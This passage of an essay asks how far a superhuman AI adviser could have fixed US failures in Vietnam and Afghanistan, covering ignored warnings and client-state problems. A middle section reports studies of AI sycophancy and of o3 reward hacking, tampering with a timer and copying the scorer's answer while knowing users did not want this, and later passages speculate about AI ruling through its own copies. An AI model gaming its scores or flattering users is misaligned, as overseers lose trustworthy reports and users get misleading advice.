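Gelb and Betts argue that presidents and their advisers were pessimistic about the Vietnam War most of the time, with a few short bursts of hope. They knew their steps would not win the war, and chose them because the alternatives looked worse. This contradicts the usual account, in which presidents slid into the war by small steps, each time believing that one more would be enough. Gelb and Betts quote two rules that the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg thought every president followed: do not lose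 the rest of Vietnam before the next election, and do not commit ground troops to a land war in Asia. Until 1965, presidents did roughly the minimum needed to avoid defeat, and rejected both withdrawal and the larger measures others urged.

A president can escalate a war he thinks is unwinnable without anyone having misread a report or deceived a superior. Suppose he believes that leaving Vietnam now would lose him the next election, and that sending more advisers and money would delay defeat by three years. He might then send them, and his successor would face the same choice with more American lives and prestige already committed.

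Komer agrees that leaders mostly understood the problem. His complaint is about what happened to their orders afterwards, so both accounts could be true, but they have different implications for AI. If Komer is right, someone who could make the organisations carry out the policy might have got a much better result. If Gelb and Betts are right, an adviser who worked out the true odds would have told presidents little they did not know. A good adviser might still have questioned the goal. Presidents feared what losing Vietnam would do to America's position elsewhere, but within Southeast Asia, communism spread only to Laos and Cambodia after 1975. If an adviser had forecast this in 1965, it is not obvious that any president would have accepted it or been less afraid of the voters.

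One could fairly object that a system has not "worked" in any useful sense if it pursues a doubtful goal for twenty-five years. The thesis also fits Afghanistan less well than Vietnam. Douglas Lute, a general who coordinated the Afghan war from the White House under two presidents, told SIGAR that "we didn't know what we were doing", as The Christian Science Monitor's *FOIA reveals how US government misled public on Afghanistan war* reports. If he was right, better understanding could have helped more in Afghanistan than in Vietnam.

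### The failings an AI would share

Besides having no career to protect, an AI does not go home after twelve months. Copies of one model do not belong to rival services with budgets to defend, and a model that could search the government's archives would have found the forgotten study of 1988 in seconds. (Somebody has to give it access and keep its notes, however, since a model that starts each task without a memory of the last one has a lobotomy more often than once a year.)

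Other failings in the two wars came from what people were rewarded for. AI developers also use rewards to train their models, favouring solutions that pass automatic tests and answers that people rate highly. A model can therefore learn to pass the tests without doing the intended task, or to give answers that please its raters, as a staff officer learns to please a general.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared how 11 leading models and people responded when users described things they had done. The models endorsed the users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the descriptions mentioned manipulation or deception. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more certain that they were right and less willing to reconcile. Participants also rated the flattering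 answers as better. The study looked at personal conflicts, not wars, but a president who prefers an adviser who agrees with him would be making the same mistake.

AI models can game their scores much as commanders can inflate a body count, as the testing organisation METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of AI research tasks that a program scored automatically, and o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or 30%. When asked to make code run faster, for example, o3 found the answer that the scoring program had already worked out and interfered with the timer. On a larger set of software tasks, it cheated in only 0.7% of attempts. METR thinks the rates probably differed because o3 could see exactly how the program would score it on the research tasks, just as a commander may know that headquarters counts bodies.

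Coordination is a different kind of problem, and teams of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) have it too. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. Agents who worked separately, with nobody checking them, multiplied errors about 17 times, compared with about four times under a coordinator. That difference fits Komer's view that much of the trouble in Vietnam came from the lack of any unified management.

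Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, so the exact rates are out of date. The coordination results are probably the least relevant to a superhuman strategist, since a system that plans better than the best human staffs should also be able to divide up work better. Flattery and cheating may persist, because they need not come from a lack of ability. For example, when METR asked o3 whether its tricks were what the user wanted, it answered that they were not. A more capable model with the same incentives could be harder to catch.

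The institutional reading explains a lot about why these wars were so expensive and why the Americans learned so slowly, but less about why they lost, because the reformed campaigns produced better fighting and safer districts without producing governments that could survive on their own. Komer himself thought the incapacity of the Saigon regimes may have been the greatest single constraint on what the United States could achieve.

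An AI adviser would remove only part of the organisational obstacle. It could remember what earlier staffs had learned and notice that the body count was misleading, provided its developers had not trained it to tell commanders what they liked to hear. But it would still have to work with the same president and the same army. An AI that made the decisions and had its own machines to execute them would escape most of the problems Komer describes. If it had to work through human soldiers and officials, it would still have to contend with many of their habits, though it could dismiss those who lied to it.

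## Accurate warnings that leaders did not act on

Even an adviser with a perfect memory and no wish to please cannot help leaders who do not act on its advice. Governments have disregarded accurate warnings even when the stakes were very high. Four cases are well documented: the American bombing of North Vietnam, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Arab attack on Israel in 1973 and the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

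### Bombing North Vietnam

By early 1964 Walt Rostow, the head of policy planning at the State Department, was arguing that bombing North Vietnam would make it call off the war in the South. The North had built some industry that it would not want to lose, he reasoned, and it would fear becoming dependent on China. Ford, in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, describes what happened when officials tested this idea. (Ford was a senior CIA analyst at the time and took part in some of the events.)

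A group of twelve officials from several agencies reported on 1 March that the bombing would probably fail. At best, it said, the North might reduce its support for the insurgents for a while, giving Saigon time to improve. The group also warned that South Vietnam's government might crumble during the campaign, and that failure would then be worse because the United States would have committed itself more deeply. Ford found no sign in the files that Rostow ever told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that Rusk's own study group had rejected the idea.

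In April the Pentagon tested it again in a war game called SIGMA I-64. Three teams of about 15 players took part, according to the archive record of the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. North Vietnam responded to the bombing by sending more troops south, and the American side had to choose between a humiliating retreat and a much bigger war that might bring in China. A second game in September, SIGMA II, had more senior players, including the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. It ended in stalemate. In the game, the officer playing the president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965, and President Johnson actually did so on 8 March.

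Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found no evidence that the wargame results went beyond Defense Secretary McNamara to President Johnson. LeMay and Bundy were among those who dismissed the games as biased against air power. McNamara thought the games gave too much weight to human emotions and too little to rational calculations of damage.

In November an intelligence panel explained that the North could stand the bombing because most North Vietnamese lived in farming villages that largely supported themselves, so destroying factories would not change their daily lives much. Johnson's principal advisers did not mention the panel's doubts when they met him on 19 November, and the final report two days later also omitted those doubts. A summary of the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war) on the Pulitzer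 Prizes website supports Ford on the main point, that the bombing went ahead although the intelligence agencies judged that it would not make Hanoi stop.

Still, Johnson had some reason to distrust the CIA. In 1963 its director, John McCone, sent back a gloomy draft estimate on Vietnam and got a much more hopeful one, just before the situation became much worse. In October 1964 another estimate predicted that the North would probably respond to gradual bombing by suspending its attacks for a time. The State Department's own intelligence bureau correctly predicted more attacks. The estimators had also been wrong in 1962 about whether the Soviet Union was putting nuclear weapons in Cuba. McCone wanted heavier bombing than Johnson did, so the president heard more than one view from the agency.

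Johnson also wrote in December 1964, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air," which fits Gelb and Betts's account of presidents who knew they were unlikely to win. Ford suggests that even advisers who accepted the CIA's arguments may have thought the crisis required a gamble. Most CIA analysts believed that the war depended on a better government in Saigon, but South Vietnam had seven governments in 1964, and Johnson could not create a good one by command.

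### Three surprise attacks

The Soviet Union had plenty of warning before Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. Steury's (2006) review of David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* cites a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. History News Network describes some that predicted when Germany would attack. In December 1940 a Soviet agent reported that Hitler planned to declare war the following March. By the end of February the same agent was giving a provisional date of 20 May. In April an informant in Prague correctly predicted the second half of June.

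Stalin was certain that Hitler would not attack the Soviet Union before dealing with Britain, and the Germans encouraged this belief. In two secret letters, which may or may not be genuine, Hitler told him that German troops were moving east to escape British bombing and to hide preparations to invade Britain. This gave Stalin an innocent explanation for the army gathering on his border. On one report warning of a June attack, he wrote "English provocation! Investigate!" in red ink, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stalin's Blindness*.

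Soviet intelligence officers could see what Stalin wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence until July 1940, insisted on telling him the truth. He lost his post, and the regime shot him in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, prospered while suppressing or altering reports that contradicted Stalin.

In 1973 both American and Israeli intelligence agencies misread the evidence of a coming war. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney 2012) reports that by 29 September the CIA had a report of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions. On 4 October American analysts still thought major fighting unlikely, and two days later Egypt and Syria attacked. The analysts had relied partly on Israel, assuming that it would know if it was in danger.

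Israel's military intelligence had similar reports. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes an assessment from 2 October that opens with information that a major Syrian attack is coming, followed by the explanation that the Syrians do not think they could succeed alone. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, Israel's official inquiry blamed what it called "the concept", military intelligence's assumption that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft to take on Israel's air force, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Southern Command gave his superior papers on Egypt's preparations for war. On the night of 4 October, an Egyptian agent, Ashraf Marwan, sent word that war was imminent, according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal failures of Yom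 Kippur War*.

The head of Israeli military intelligence, Eli Zeira, also had secret "special means" of collecting intelligence that he did not switch on. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that his superiors believed these were running and had found nothing to act on, which gave them a false reason to feel safe.

The concept was wrong about the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, who could gain from a war without winning it. CIA analysts had recognised this in a May 1973 estimate, nearly five months before the war. They wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so despite the military consequences, perhaps to force the United States to intervene. The American agencies still concluded in October that Sadat would not attack.

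Fifty years later, Israel had Hamas's plan before the attack. Its intelligence services had found an early version in 2018, and in May 2022 they obtained a detailed one, code-named Jericho Wall. The Week's *Israel reportedly had actual Hamas attack plan a year before Oct. 7*, summarising The New York Times, describes a document of roughly 40 pages that set out the kind of invasion in which Hamas later killed about 1,200 people.

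Most of the senior officers who discussed Hamas's plan thought the group was using it to build up its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon, according to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*. Southern Command's most extreme scenario had several dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, but thousands crossed at more than 100 on the day of the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan and even used the same quotation from the Quran. A colonel called the scenario "totally imaginative" and proposed waiting patiently, The Jerusalem Post reports. Another officer reminded colleagues of the 1973 war.

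Some people who needed the plan did not see it before the attack. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, has said he learned of it only afterwards. Some senior officers read the 2022 version without knowing about the one from 2018, so they did not realise how long Hamas had been working on the idea. Ynet reports that the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, received information about the plan in 2018. In a statement carried in February 2026 by the Greek site Liberal.gr, he replied that he had seen only a general idea for a raid, which military intelligence had called unlikely.

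Israel has held several military inquiries but, as of July 2026, no state commission. *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reports that the army's inquiry found nobody had asked "what if we're wrong?" about Hamas. A retired general, Roni Numa, has led a later inquiry into Jericho Wall. The newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reported that it was unfinished in July 2026, but that its preliminary view was that Israel had enough information and misinterpreted it. Numa was surprised that some units had thought a speech-to-text system could replace Arabic specialists who understood the culture, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026).

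### Why the warnings failed to persuade

Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, but the signals that pointed to Pearl Harbor arrived among many others that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing, which she called noise. The relevant signals were easy to pick out only after the attack. Her explanation fits Moscow in 1941, where true reports were mixed with German disinformation and wrong dates. It does not fit Vietnam, where officials asked a clear question and several groups gave much the same answer. Jericho Wall was not a faint signal either, although the warnings about it competed for attention with Hamas's rockets, which the general staff considered the main threat from Gaza.

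Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new evidence to what they already think, and that this is often sensible, since facts make little sense without some theory. Suppose an Israeli officer puts the chance that Hamas intends to invade at 2%, and thinks Hamas is ten times as likely to have a plan like Jericho Wall if it does intend to as if it does not. Reading the plan should raise his estimate only to about 17%, so he can reasonably remain doubtful. Suppose he then hears of the matching exercise, which he considers five times as likely if Hamas intends to invade. His estimate should now rise to about 50%. But if he dismissed the plan and went back to 2%, the exercise raises it only to about 9%. An officer who dismisses each such report and returns to 2% before the next will never change his mind, however many he reads.

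The Agranat Commission's account of the concept is an example of Jervis's argument, but that account has critics. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that the commission was hostile to the intelligence officers and needed a plausible charge against them.

*Analysis, War, and Decision*, a 1978 article by Richard Betts, argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence is ambiguous and most remedies create problems of their own. If analysts warn more readily, leaders get more false alarms and stop listening. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues come to treat the objections as routine. Israel tried a similar remedy in September 2023, when it set up "red teams" to question its assumptions about Hamas. At the end of the month, the teams largely agreed with the prevailing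 view that Hamas's leader in Gaza was being pragmatic and did not want to escalate.

Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) distinguishes between leaders neglecting unwelcome intelligence and pressing the agencies to change it. He argues that leaders tend to apply pressure when they have publicly committed to a policy and face strong opposition at home. Johnson's government both neglected intelligence and applied pressure. In March 1964 it made the domino theory part of its official policy. The theory held that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down most of its neighbours. Some weeks later the government asked the CIA whether this was true. The CIA answered that the rest of East Asia would probably not fall quickly, with the possible exception of Cambodia, and the government ignored the answer. By 1967 Johnson needed to show progress in the war. Ford describes how political pressure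 that year helped produce an official estimate of enemy strength well below the real number.

These explanations have different implications for a superhuman analyst. It should be better than people at separating signals from noise and at combining weak evidence without forgetting any of it. But a president who wanted a different answer could still ask its makers to adjust the system.

### How often a warning is right

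The warnings in these four cases are famous because they came true. Historians do not write much about invasions that analysts wrongly predicted. This is another selection effect, and it makes analysts look better, and leaders more foolish, than they were. Sadat had threatened war repeatedly in the two years before 1973. A Soviet officer who believed every report in early 1941 would have expected a German invasion in March and again in May. Steury adds that some of the German movements that Murphy counts as warnings may have been unrelated to the invasion, and that Stalin had no particular reason to trust Churchill or Roosevelt when they tried to alert him. The American postmortem on the 1973 war said that events could not have seemed as clear beforehand as they did afterwards.

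Leaders can find it hard to act on warnings because most may be false, even from an analyst who foresees most attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 1%, and an analyst warns before 90% of attacks but also in 10% of quiet months. In 1,000 months there will be about 10 attacks and 990 quiet months. The analyst will give about 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones, so only about 8% of the warnings will be right. A leader who hears a warning about every nine months, but sees an attack only about once in eight years, will probably stop paying attention.

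If the analyst caught every attack, the share of its warnings that were correct would rise only to about 9%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the analyst warned in 1% of quiet months instead of 10%, it would give about 10 false warnings for every 9 correct ones, so about 48% of its warnings would be correct. A superhuman analyst could therefore be very valuable just by giving fewer false warnings.

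The problem is so difficult because attacks are rare. In a crisis, when the monthly chance of an attack might be 20%, even the first analyst's warnings would be right about 69% of the time.

However, a warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. If a precaution would prevent the whole loss, a warning with an 8% chance of being right justifies it whenever the loss would be more than 12.5 times as large as the burden of the precaution. At a 48% chance, the loss only has to be about twice as large. Sending more companies to the Gaza border in 2023 would have been a small burden for Israel compared with what it lost, so its officers did not need to be convinced that Hamas would attack before sending them. Stalin's choice was harder because he feared that mobilising would provoke the war he wanted to avoid. He even let German aircraft fly reconnaissance missions deep into Soviet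 territory.

Historians may also have counted some accurate warnings as false because leaders took precautions and the attack never came. If Israel had reinforced the border in September 2023 and Hamas had then called off the attack, the analyst from Unit 8200 would have looked like an alarmist.

### What a better analyst could change

A system that could search all of Israel's intelligence files would probably have connected the 2018 and 2022 plans and matched them to the exercises. It might also have noticed that Zeira's special means were producing nothing because they were off. Greater analytical ability should reduce such mistakes in handling information.

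Deception is harder to overcome, because a good deceiver gives the analyst evidence that fits two explanations equally well. In 1973 Egypt and Syria moved their troops under cover of exercises like those of earlier years. If Sadat was about as likely to hold such exercises when bluffing as when preparing to attack, seeing them should not have changed even a very clever analyst's estimate of the chance of war. A better analyst would look for evidence that the deceiver had not thought to fake, such as hospitals emptying beds, and might find some. But a careful enemy would try to fake that too, or would tell so few people about the attack that there was little to find.

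Sometimes analysts cannot discover an enemy's decision because the enemy has not yet made one. Israeli investigators now think that Hamas came close to launching its attack at least twice before October 2023, in the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Its head of operations, Raad Saad, who had written the plan, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel to destroy Hamas in response. If Hamas's leaders were undecided in March 2022, even the best possible analyst could have told Israel only that an attack was quite likely, and would have had to keep saying so for eighteen months while no attack came.

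Better knowledge may not change what a leader wants to do. In 1942 Hitler told the Finnish commander, Marshal Mannerheim, that he had invaded the Soviet Union with no idea how many tanks it had. He said that knowing would have made the decision harder, but that he would have invaded anyway.

An AI that made the decisions itself would still have to decide how to respond to a 48% chance of attack. If it struck first each time, it would start about as many unnecessary wars as it prevented.

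### Whether leaders would listen to a machine

Experiments suggest that officials treat advice from algorithms much as they treat advice from people. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from an AI system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when these agreed with their own professional judgement, and explanations of the system's reasoning did not increase their trust. This is the problem Jervis described, and it casts some doubt on the hope that an AI could persuade leaders by explaining itself well.

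*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. An experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants found no sign that they deferred more to the algorithm. The study came soon after a scandal over an algorithm that the Dutch authorities had used to look for benefit fraud, which may have made the civil servants more careful than usual.

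Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A minister who has used a chatbot for a few months may therefore be more easily misled than a minister who has never used one.

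None of these people was deciding whether to go to war, and the systems were far from superhuman. A leader might trust an AI more after seeing it make thousands of good predictions about elections, prices and troop movements. But he could not check its record on surprise attacks this way, because at one attack every eight years he would see at most one or two while in office. He would have to assume that an AI that predicts common events well can also predict rare ones that an enemy is trying to hide.

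Leaders who trusted an AI would face the opposite danger of relying too much on the absence of a warning. Zeira's superiors were reassured when his special means produced no warning, and many Israelis now say that their army relied too much on technical intelligence before 2023. If an AI detected 90% of attacks and had a 1% false alarm rate, a month without a warning should lower the estimated chance of attack from 1% to about 0.1%, and a government might reasonably send troops home. An enemy who learned how to avoid triggering the AI's warnings could then attack a border that was more weakly defended than it would have been without the AI.

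## Allied governments with aims of their own

A leader who believes every accurate warning may still need another government to act on it. In Vietnam and Afghanistan, the United States could bomb the enemy on its own, but it relied on the governments in Saigon and Kabul to appoint provincial governors, collect taxes and promote their own officers. These governments often did so in ways that American officials thought would lose the war, but the United States kept paying them.

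Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the patron) pays an agent (here the client) to do something it cannot do itself, or cannot do as cheaply. *Building Security Forces & Stabilizing Nations* (Biddle 2017) gives the example of a homeowner who wants tireless work for little money and a carpenter who wants high wages for lighter work. The difference between what the principal wanted and what it gets is called "agency loss".

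A general in an allied army that the United States pays for might rather leave his brother-in-law in charge of a regiment than give it to a better officer. His interests would then diverge from the Americans'. He might also send out no patrols at night and report that he did, which is hidden action, or know which of his colonels are plotting against the president when the Americans do not, which is hidden information. Better intelligence can expose the missing patrols and perhaps the plot, but it will not change the general's preference for his brother-in-law.

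### A threat the client can ignore

Suppose victory is worth 10 to the patron and aid costs it 4. The client has a 50% chance of winning if it leaves its army and ministries as they are, and an 80% chance if it reforms them. The patron's expected gain is therefore 4 with reform (8 minus 4) and 1 without it (5 minus 4). The patron threatens to leave unless the client reforms. But it would get nothing by leaving and 1 by staying even without reform, so a client that can work this out will not believe the threat.

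The client may have a good reason to refuse to reform its army. Suppose it cares only about staying in power, and a reformed army would have a 50% chance of overthrowing it after a victory. Reform would then cut its chance of surviving from 50% to 40%. If its chance without aid is 10%, it would reform if that were the only way to keep the aid, but it can keep the aid without reforming.

Perfect monitoring would not change the patron's incentive to stay. Even if the patron could watch every meeting in the presidential palace and knew for certain that the client had not reformed, it would still gain 1 by staying.

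The cost of the aid matters. If aid cost 6, the patron would lose 1 by supporting an unreformed client and gain 2 by supporting a reformed one, so its threat to leave would be credible and the client would reform. This patron ends up with 2, while the one with cheaper aid gets only 1. If aid cost 9, the patron would lose even with reform, so the client would expect it to leave anyway and would have no reason to risk reforming. The client must believe both that the patron will leave if it doesn't reform and that the patron will stay if it does. Biddle argues that these two beliefs undermine each other in practice, since forceful threats to leave make an ally doubt the patron's promises to stay, and vice versa.

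Dalton (2016), in *Smart Conditions*, also explains leverage by how vulnerable each side is. In Dalton's example of changed behaviour, Sierra Leone in 2007, the recipient was highly vulnerable and the donor, Britain, was not. The United States was the vulnerable side in its dealings with Egypt from 2011 to 2013.

The worked example happens only once, but patrons and clients usually deal with each other for years. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models such a relationship. In each period a government either leaves a local ruler to keep order, without seeing how hard he tries, or intervenes with force, which hurts them both. After a large riot, the government cannot tell whether he was lazy or unlucky. Even in the best arrangement available to them, it must sometimes intervene, because otherwise he would stop trying. It cannot credibly threaten to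 punish him forever, so each intervention has to end, and a harsher one has to end sooner. Better monitoring would be valuable because a government that could see his effort would not need to punish bad luck. But monitoring helps only because the prospect of later cooperation makes the government's threat believable.

### Presidents who fear their own officers

In *Small Footprint, Small Payoff*, Biddle, Macdonald and Baker (2018) studied American programmes to train, advise and equip allied armies. They found that such programmes can usually achieve modest results at best, and only when American policy is intrusive and conditional, which it rarely is.

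The main reason, according to Biddle, is that leaders of weak states often fear their own officers more than they fear insurgents. They buy officers off, involve them in crimes so that a change of regime would endanger them, or deliberately weaken the army with overlapping chains of command. Such a leader fears the skilled, honest and independent army that the Americans want to build. In Iraq the United States spent over $25 billion on the security forces between 2003 and 2011, while the prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, replaced the few apolitical officers the Americans had managed to install. Iraq could also turn to Iran whenever the Americans threatened to withhold aid.

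Such clients are common because countries with good governments rarely need this kind of help. Biddle cites a study finding that the United States tends to give more military aid to governments that vote with it less often at the United Nations. He also finds that more corrupt states get more aid, though the correlation is weak, at about 0.14.

South Vietnam fits his account. Its president until 1963, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived an attempted coup by his own paratroopers in 1960. He promoted officers for loyalty and kept reliable units near Saigon to protect himself. In the autumn of 1963 the Kennedy administration suspended some aid and let discontented generals know that it would not oppose a coup. They overthrew and killed him in November. The unstable governments that followed were even less able to carry out reforms, so Washington did not gain a more useful client by removing the stubborn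 Diem.

South Korea is Biddle's example of success. After the North invaded in 1950, the United States took command of the South Korean army, sent almost 3,000 advisers, gave them control of unit budgets and later took over the appointment of officers. By January 1953 South Korean units held 59% of the front line and inflicted half of the enemy's casualties. But the invasion had also changed what President Syngman Rhee wanted, because the North Korean army was now a more urgent danger to him than his own generals. Before the invasion, American aid and training had achieved little.

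### Ghost soldiers

In Afghanistan, corrupt commanders listed soldiers who did not exist and pocketed their pay, which the United States provided. In mid-2016 American headquarters reported 319,595 Afghan soldiers and police. SIGAR (2016) contrasted this with an Afghan official's estimate, reported by the Associated Press, of around 120,000. One official's estimate is weak evidence for the whole country, but reports from the provinces also described large numbers of missing men. The new police chief of Helmand said that 40 to 50% of the roughly 26,000 men assigned to the province "did not exist physically" when he asked for help. According to 1TV News, a later Afghan government assessment found that 50 to 70% of police positions in Helmand and three other provinces were filled only on paper.

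The Americans tried to improve their monitoring. In 2019 the recorded number of Afghan troops fell by nearly 42,000, probably because officials had removed ghost soldiers, according to *Afghanistan Loses 42,000 Troops in Crackdown on 'Ghost Soldiers'* (2019). The Pentagon also spent $64.8 million on a new payroll system. But SIGAR's audit *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) found that the system had no electronic link to the database of fingerprints and other biometric records. About 7,100 of its 175,195 personnel records contained duplicate identity numbers, and one listed 2050 as the year the man joined. Pentagon officials admitted that the Afghan finance ministry could alter payment data without their noticing if the totals stayed the same.

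Any competent analyst, human or machine, would have queried the recruit from 2050. But the Americans had known about ghost soldiers for years, although some of their own officers had reasons to report a large Afghan army, and their agreements with the ministries allowed them to withhold money. Officials say they did penalise the defence ministry for missing deadlines to correct its data, but SIGAR concluded that they had not used all their powers. The United States had also committed to paying these salaries until 2024, and cutting off the money might have driven away real soldiers in the middle of a war. Like the patron in the example, Washington seems to have preferred keeping a client that cheated to having none.

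### Whether conditions on aid work

The political scientist Walter Ladwig thinks patrons can get much more from their clients than this. In *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (2016), he studied the civil war in El Salvador, where the United States supported the government against left-wing rebels from 1979 to 1992. The United States alternated between giving aid freely in the hope of goodwill and attaching strict conditions. Ladwig says in a Good Authority interview, *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency*, that conditions led to more compliance, while generosity brought little in return. At the end of 1983, for example, Vice President George H.W. Bush went to El Salvador in secret with an ultimatum, and a period of political reform followed.

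Ladwig's later book, *The Forgotten Front*, adds the Philippines and South Vietnam between 1957 and 1964. According to a 2018 NDU Press review, he found that clients almost always complied when aid had conditions and never did when the patron offered only inducements.

*Proxy Wars*, a book of case studies by Eli Berman, David Lake and others, is also fairly encouraging. Berman (2021), in *Book Talk*, says that in six of the book's nine cases, patrons saw their clients cheating and tightened incentives and monitoring, and the clients then complied. He thinks the United States tends to be naive at the start, as when it believed Maliki's assurances that his government would include the Sunni minority.

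These findings support the institutional reading, since a better-run government could learn to attach conditions. But Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, points out that only three of Ladwig's 16 episodes in El Salvador involved inducements, which makes the comparison lopsided. Ladwig's two categories also simplify what happened. Congress often wanted conditions that Reagan's White House resisted, and El Salvador's presidents struggled to control their own army.

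Patrons may also attach conditions mostly when they are prepared to leave, in which case their willingness to leave explains much of the conditions' apparent effect. Ucko notes that the first Bush administration put much more pressure on El Salvador to negotiate an end to the war than Reagan's had, mainly because the Cold War was ending. In terms of the worked example, victory had become worth less to the United States, so its threats became more believable without American officials having to become any cleverer.

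A policy can also fail even when the client government complies. In 1984 the United States used its leverage to make El Salvador adopt unpopular austerity measures. Thousands of people protested, and the economy grew by only 1% between 1984 and 1989. Ucko suggests that clients sometimes resist because they know better than the patron what is politically feasible in their own country.

### Winning without reform

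Jacqueline Hazelton, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, doubts that client governments need to reform at all. In *The Hearts and Minds Fallacy* (2017), she argues that governments defeat insurgents by doing three things. They make small concessions to rival elites such as warlords, who supply fighters and information. They use force to control civilians and so keep supplies from the insurgents. And they attack the insurgents until they lose the will and ability to fight.

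Her policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Why Good Governance Does Not Defeat Insurgencies*, describes how this worked in three campaigns. In Malaya the British forced about half a million civilians into camps and controlled their food. In Dhofar, a region of Oman, British-led forces turned villages into armed camps and bombed areas where civilians lived. In El Salvador the government murdered peaceful opponents and destroyed villages. In all three, she finds little or no reform before the insurgents' defeat and no growth in popular support. Her later book, *Bullets Not Ballots* (Hazelton 2021), makes the same case about several more wars, including those against communist rebels in Greece and the Philippines.

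Ladwig and Hazelton both use El Salvador as a case, and they could both be right, because he explains how the Americans got concessions and she argues that the concessions did not decide the war. Perhaps neither account explains how the war ended. According to War on the Rocks, it had reached a stalemate by the mid-1980s, and developments "largely unrelated to the counterinsurgency campaign" eventually broke that stalemate.

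Victories without reform are good evidence that reform is not necessary, but much weaker evidence that Hazelton's three steps cause victory. For that, she would also need to show that governments that took those steps rarely lost. The Afghan government made many deals with warlords, and the Americans and their allies used enormous force in Vietnam, yet both wars were lost. Hazelton could answer that in both wars the insurgents had supplies and safe havens across a border, and nobody managed to cut them off.

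If she is right, the patron in the worked example was wrong to think that reform would raise the chance of victory to 80%, and should not have asked for it. A superhuman strategist might have seen this, and might also have been very good at judging which warlord to buy and for how much. But it would still have depended on the client to make the deal and keep it.

### Better monitoring, or no client at all

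A superhuman analyst working for the patron could probably expose most hidden action. It could compare payrolls with phone records, food deliveries and satellite pictures of barracks to estimate how many soldiers lived there. Berman points out that the patron still has satellites and phone intercepts after its troops go home, but that its monitoring gets worse and its leverage declines very quickly. An AI would learn more from the satellites, but that would not restore the patron's leverage.

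Monitoring could help more if the patron rewarded reform instead of threatening to leave. In the worked example, reform raises the patron's expected gain from 1 to 4, so the patron could give up as much as 3 to get it, perhaps by protecting the president from a coup. If it could check each step, it could reward each one in turn, and neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. But the client would know how badly the patron wanted the reform and could hold out for most of the 3.

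Those who blame institutions can reply that patrons create much of their own weakness. Biddle notes that American administrations often win domestic support for aid by calling an ally vital to national security, from which the ally also learns that the aid will continue whatever it does. A good strategist would warn against this before the first payment, and might choose another client or find reforms that the client could accept. South Vietnam's government, for instance, tolerated proper training for small special forces units because they did not threaten it as a better regular army would have.

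The best answer from those who see limits is that a patron usually helps a weak client because it badly wants to win, and a cleverer patron would want this just as much. The client could also have a capable AI to advise it on how far it can refuse the patron.

An AI acting for itself might use machines or copies of itself instead of client governments. That would solve the problem only if they shared its aims. Even exact copies would be rivals if each wanted to rule the same country, though they would share an aim if they all wanted that country to be peaceful.

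An AI that governed through copies of itself would also have to manage without local people's consent. Machines can guard a road, but if the AI wants farmers to pay taxes and villagers to report bombers, they can withhold their cooperation just as a client government can. David Lake argues, according to Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, that the more a client depends on its patron, the less able it is to make the local deals it needs, because local people rarely want what the patron wants. A copy of the patron would be the most dependent client possible. Lake's point would not matter to an AI that only wanted a country's minerals and had machines to dig them up, but the United States was trying to leave behind governments that could survive on their own.

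## What civilians know and whom they tell

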